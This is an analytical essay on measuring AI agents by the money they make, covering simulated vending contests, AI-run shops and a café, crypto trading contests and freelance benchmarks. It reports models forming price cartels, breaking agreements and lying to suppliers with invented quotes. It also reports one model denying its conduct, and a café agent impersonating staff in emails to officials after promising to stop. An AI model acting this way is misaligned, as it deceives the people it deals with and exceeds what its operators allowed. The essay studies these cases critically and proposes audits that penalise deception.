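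A PPO agent would be much harder to train, because it would have to negotiate in English. Training would also be slow. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so if each message counts as one timestep, the million timesteps of practice in gg-bench would cover about 170 to 330 years of business. A language model would have to write the suppliers' replies throughout. Researchers could avoid the negotiation by giving the agent a fixed price list and letting it decide only what to stock and what to charge. Running language models under the same conditions would show how much of their profit comes from bargaining.

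### Cartels and invented quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another and trade, but each is scored on its own balance. In the first reports of price-fixing, from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to coordinate prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in the simulation.

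Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a later round. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottled drink that cost $1.50 wholesale. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 too. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for its rival to be fined or disqualified, Inc. Russia reports. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

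Models running a business alone also deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could still see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had agreed with one supplier, reduced them all by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that it had been paying these lower prices for months. In another run, after its supplier refused it a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competing supplier matched them.

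The prompt doesn't include instructions to do any of this, but it does say that the model will be "judged solely" on its bank balance. That score rewards both making a price agreement and being the first to break it. Suppose, again with invented sales figures, that three machines sell 30 bottles of water a day between them. At the agreed price of $2.15, each owner sells ten and makes a daily profit of $6.50. An owner who secretly drops to $2.14 might sell all 30 and make $19.20 a day until the others notice. If they then compete the price down to $1.60, each makes $1.00 a day.

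In the real economy, such a plan carries risks that the simulation mostly leaves out. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and a business that cheats its suppliers or refuses refunds may lose suppliers or customers, or lose a lawsuit. In the simulation, the management accepted complaints but never acted on them, and suppliers could not check a quote from an invented competitor. In the earlier pricing example, buying cans for less added far more profit than setting a better selling price, so a false quote that a supplier believes is among the most profitable emails a model can write.

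A model can also score highly without misconduct, however. Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie, and it earned more than any model before it. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol and came last of the three in their Arena games. Behaviour can also improve or worsen between versions. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

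These comparisons can't show how much dishonesty pays, because the models also differ in skill. For example, Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone. Opus 5.5's refusal to collude can't explain that difference, because neither model had rivals to collude with. A tester could instead use one model for two sets of runs, forbid false statements in one set, and compare the balances.

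The models also recognized that they were in a simulation, so deceiving a simulated supplier may be no worse than bluffing at poker. Petersson replies that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that the models can tell them apart. The researchers accept that the Arena provides individual observations rather than a firm ranking of which models are trustworthy.

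## Can earning real money serve as a test?

Real customers and suppliers follow no published formula, unlike the simulated ones in Vending-Bench. Since 2025, companies have let models run shops and trade with real money, and researchers have scored models on jobs that clients once paid freelancers to do. The shops and trading accounts have mostly lost money, but a loss is nearly as hard to interpret as a profit.

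### Shops run by AI agents

The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, but Claudius wasn't told this.

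Claudius lost money, largely by being too generous. It offered employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff.

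Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared across four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 had replaced the original model. But the experimenters had also rewritten the instructions, shown Claudius what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers these checks one of the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic doesn't report how the old model would have done with the new tools, so the improvement doesn't show how much better the newer models reason.

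The profit also depended on the customers. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to outwit Claudius, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco run by Luna, a Claude-based agent. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000. Suleyman proposed the same stake, so the shop is one of the closest attempts at his test, although it isn't an online business. After five months Luna had sold about $20,000 of goods and had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

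Even this balance probably flatters the business. If the sales went back into the account, Luna had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI cost another $20,000 or so, which would leave only $2,500 for stock, furniture and wages. Andon Labs has to pay the AI bill, as etailment notes. Without that bill, the shop would still have had only $22,500 for five months of stock and the wages of two or three people, so the company may be covering other costs as well. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says that Luna was down $62,000 after four months, which may confuse the amount lost with the amount left.)

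Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, manages two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports takings of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in two weeks. But by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a screen in the café showed that Mona had only 18,486 kronor left of an original 300,000, a loss of 93.8%. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) gives a smaller starting budget, just over $21,000, but also reports that most of it had gone by May. Much of the money paid for setting up the café, so later figures are a better guide than the early losses to how it would do in a normal month. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that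 on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

| Shop | Period | Money or scale | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Early 2025 | One office fridge | Restocked it and acted as wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Up to December 2025 | Four machines in three cities | Approved purchases, delivered goods, undid bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
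| Andon Market | From April 2026 | $100,000 | Stocked shelves, watched the shop, corrected Luna | Just over $60,000 left after five months |
| Andon Café | From spring 2026 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) | Made and served the coffee, handled registration and tax | 18,486 kronor left in June |

### Trading contests

Trading needs far less human help than running a shop, since a program can place every order. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* introduces Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money. The company argues that fixed tests soon end up in models' training data, whereas a live market keeps changing. In the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025, six models were given the same prompts and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the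 final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost almost 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others. Those bets would have made money in a steadily falling market, so the lowest results may reflect market conditions during that fortnight as much as the models' judgement.

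The next season supports that suspicion. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025), Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12%, followed by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The same three companies had made the three worst models of the first season. The newer versions may have been better traders, but luck could easily produce the same reversal. Grok 4.20 made money in all four of the season's competitions, but these ran over the same two weeks and may have rewarded the same bets, so they may not be four independent tests of skill.

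A trading result also needs a baseline, because an agent can profit without any skill. If a market rises by 10%, an agent that borrows enough to double its stake gains nearly 20%. The simplest baseline is buy-and-hold, which means buying at the start and holding until the end. In StockBench, a 2025 benchmark that uses recent share prices, most of the language models struggled to beat buy-and-hold. A trained trading algorithm would be the counterpart of the PPO agents in earlier tests, but all six entrants in Alpha Arena's first season were language models.

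### How long does it take to rule out luck?

Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a benchmark, such as cash, divided by how much the returns vary. An annual ratio of 1, sustained for years, is a good record for a professional.

Suppose a model really does have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. Over T years, its expected excess return grows in proportion to T. The random variation grows only with the square root of T, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The expected t-statistic, which measures how far the result stands out from chance, is therefore

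t = (S × T) / √T = S × √T

where S is the annual Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they treat a result as more than luck.

| Time observed | Expected t-statistic when S = 1 | Chance that this skilled trader is behind the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.2 | 42% |
| Six months | 0.7 | 24% |
| One year | 1.0 | 16% |
| Four years | 2.0 | 2% |

The last column assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, but real markets have more extreme days than that. Even after four years, the trader would reach a t-statistic of 2 only about half the time. LiveTradeBench, another benchmark from 2025, ran 21 models on live prices for 50 days. Over that period, the same trader would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.4. A much better trader, with a Sharpe ratio of 3, would reach an expected t-statistic of 2 in a little over five months.

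Four years is far longer than any model stays current. A tester could run the model on four years of old prices instead, but its training data may include what happened in those years.

Choosing the best of several entrants makes the problem worse. The best of six equally skilled traders would, on average, finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the group's mean. Qwen3 Max finished 1.5 above it, which is about what luck alone would produce, though that doesn't prove it was lucky.

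Suleyman's target is open to the same objection if the agent can gamble. An agent with $100,000 could place fair bets until it had either $1 million or nothing. It would succeed one time in ten, because the average outcome of fair bets is still $100,000. If ten agents with no skill tried this, the chance that at least one reached $1 million would be about 65%.

### Many small jobs

Freelance work can provide far more trials in the same time. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025, contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. The model either writes code, which automated tests check, or acts as a manager and picks one of several proposals. Each success adds the job's price to the model's total, although nobody pays it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about $400,000.

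In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent passed on six projects (2.5%). Scores on the two benchmarks differ so much partly because picking a proposal is easier than delivering a finished building design. Both results are too old to be a guide to the models of December 2026.

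A difference in skill is easier to detect over many jobs. Suppose that a freelancer completes half of all jobs successfully and an agent completes 55%. For one job, the agent's lead is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the expected t-statistic is 0.1. For n independent jobs it is 0.1 × √n, which reaches 2 at 400 jobs. An agent might finish those in a few weeks, while the trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to produce equally strong evidence. If the agent staked the whole sum on one large contract instead, a success would be almost no evidence of skill.

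The jobs do have to be independent. If one faulty tool can ruin a hundred of them, they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. With a correlation of ρ between any two jobs, n jobs are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.05 reduces 400 jobs to the equivalent of 19. Prices can have a similar effect, since SWE-Lancer's $32,000 job counts as much as 640 of its $50 jobs. A tester should therefore report the share of jobs completed as well as the money.

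By this standard, a shop is closer to one large bet than to many small ones. Andon Market may serve thousands of customers, but they all come to the same street and see the same stock, so a badly chosen location would hurt every sale.

### Other explanations for the money

Starting capital affects how long an agent has to learn. Rent alone at Andon Market would use up Luna's $100,000 in just over 13 months. A poorer agent making the same decisions would have to stop sooner. A richer one could leave its money in the bank. At 4% interest, $100,000 would have earned about $1,700 in the five months in which Luna lost nearly $40,000.

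Lack of a legal identity has hampered Mona more than any difficulty reasoning about coffee. Many Swedish services require BankID, a digital identity that an AI can't obtain. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona therefore chose suppliers that didn't require it, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. People had to register the business and handle its taxes. A human manager with the same abilities could have compared prices, so some of the café's costs come from the law, not the model. But Mona could have asked a colleague to compare them, so the law only partly accounts for the decision.

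Publicity can make a bad shop look good for a while. Many of the café's visitors come mainly to talk to Mona through a telephone handset, according to tportal. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a page from the San Francisco shop written in Luna's voice after 13 days of trading, acknowledges that novelty brings people in only once. Publicity can also hurt a shop. Anthropic's employees and the Wall Street Journal's reporters haggled with Claudius partly because they knew it was an AI, and few human shopkeepers have customers who try to cheat them for fun.

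Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to Luna. Its employees unlock the shop, stock the shelves and decide which of its instructions to follow. One clerk ignores requests to check something in the back because the sales floor would be left unattended, and says in an interview quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Another told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss", as Entrepreneur reports. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. Andon Labs has also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

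Such help usually raises the score, but Luna's staff may also have made the shop less profitable by ignoring good instructions. Without a record of who decided what, a tester can't tell which effect was larger. The agents clearly did some of the work themselves. According to Fortune (2026), the café's agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

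Profit can be useless as a measure of a model's ability when the model competes against copies of itself. If ten traders use the same model and bet against one another, their gains and losses add up to zero before fees, however capable the model is. Ten shops run by one model might all pick the same popular product and undercut one another until none made a profit. Sharing a model can also be a weakness when copies work together. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic added an AI chief executive to supervise Claudius. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic notes that it shared Claudius's blind spots because the two used the same underlying model.

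An agent can also profit by breaking rules. While applying for an alcohol licence, Mona emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs employees because it had concluded that officials would take real people more seriously. It promised to stop, then did it again under another employee's name. In a short test, a trick like this can increase profit before anyone discovers it, and a fine that arrives after the final day doesn't reduce the score. According to etailment, Petersson of Andon Labs says that more ruthless models have been more profitable in tests.

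Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because it was trained to be helpful and so acted like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a low profit may reflect how a developer wanted a model to behave, and a tougher prompt might raise profit without improving the model's reasoning.

### Is running a business new to a language model?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about shopkeeping, trading and freelance work. A model that buys wholesale, doubles the price and monitors its stock is following advice available in thousands of places. By the standards used for games, a new shop resembles a new level of a familiar game, with unfamiliar customers and suppliers but mostly familiar rules.

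Some of the failures in these shops support this view, because the models already had the knowledge they needed. In Project Vend, an employee suggested a contract to fix the price of onions in advance. The AI chief executive called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds of onions. Another employee then pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. The ban is a well-known curiosity that Claude had probably read about. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Both agents could have avoided their mistakes without discovering a new rule, but they failed to apply something they knew to the decision they were making. Claude Opus 4.7 failed in a similar way in ARC-AGI-3, when it learned what two actions did but never combined them.

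The three kinds of test also differ in how much of their material is new. Live trading is safe from leaks because tomorrow's prices can't be in any training data, though trading strategies are thoroughly documented. SWE-Lancer is the most exposed to leaks, since its jobs come from a public code repository and the accepted solutions may be in a later model's training data.

### The case for real money

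Anthropic defends these experiments by arguing that a model's economic usefulness depends on working for days or weeks without intervention. Someone can be good at puzzles and still fail as a shopkeeper because they forget to order stock, which a puzzle benchmark won't reveal. Profit after the cost of running the model is also close to what an employer wants to know. Anthropic points out that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect to be adopted if it matches human performance at a lower cost.

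Real businesses also produce situations that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to invent, such as a manager without BankID. When an employee reported shoplifting from the office fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Another time, staff persuaded Claudius that they had elected one of their colleagues as the real chief executive, and Project Vend's organisers had to take back control.

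This is a good argument for running real shops and reading the logs, but a weaker one for using the balance as a score, because none of these incidents show up in the balance. Andon Labs seems to value the observations more than the balance. Its founders told Observer that they aren't chasing retail margins and want to find out what Luna can and can't handle.

### A design that could work

A tester could keep Suleyman's $100,000 but divide it among 20 small online shops, each run separately by the same model with $5,000 for six months. Suppose profits have a standard deviation of $2,000 across shops. If the tester compares one AI-run shop with one human-run shop, the standard error of the difference is about $2,800. With 20 of each, it falls to about $630, so an average difference of $1,300 would be fairly convincing. The shops should sell different goods in different places, because otherwise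 a single trend could raise or lower profits at all of them. The tester should also set the test's end date in advance and report the average of all 20 shops, including any that went bankrupt.

The $5,000 has to cover every cost, including the model's own computing. Each shop would start with the same registered company, bank account and payment service, which removes the BankID problem. No shop would advertise itself as an AI experiment. Customers who contact a shop may have a right to know whether they are dealing with an AI, so the tester could have an AI answer all customer messages in both groups and let the model or the person make the business decisions.

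Human helpers would carry out only written requests, and would log their hours and any advice they gave. Their pay, at a normal wage, would come out of the budget. If a helper had to prevent a disaster, the tester would record the actual result and an estimate of what the result would have been without the help.

Auditors would then read each shop's messages and contracts. They could cancel any profit from deception, deduct a penalty larger than the gain, and publish the number of violations next to the balance. If they only cancelled the profit, an agent would have nothing to lose by cheating. The auditors should hold the human shopkeepers to the same rules.

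For the human baseline, the tester would recruit people who are new to retail and give them the same budget, tools and helpers. Experienced shopkeepers would show how much room for improvement remains. The specialised baseline could be a simple fixed-rule program or a trained pricing algorithm. A trading test would instead use buy-and-hold and a trained trading algorithm, and a freelance test would use specialist software for the job.

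Organising 20 shops is a lot of work, but it is becoming easier. In September 2026 Andon Labs released a research preview of Pion, a platform for handing businesses over to AI agents, partly so that other people could run many more of these experiments. However, the developer may well replace the model running the shops before the six months are over.
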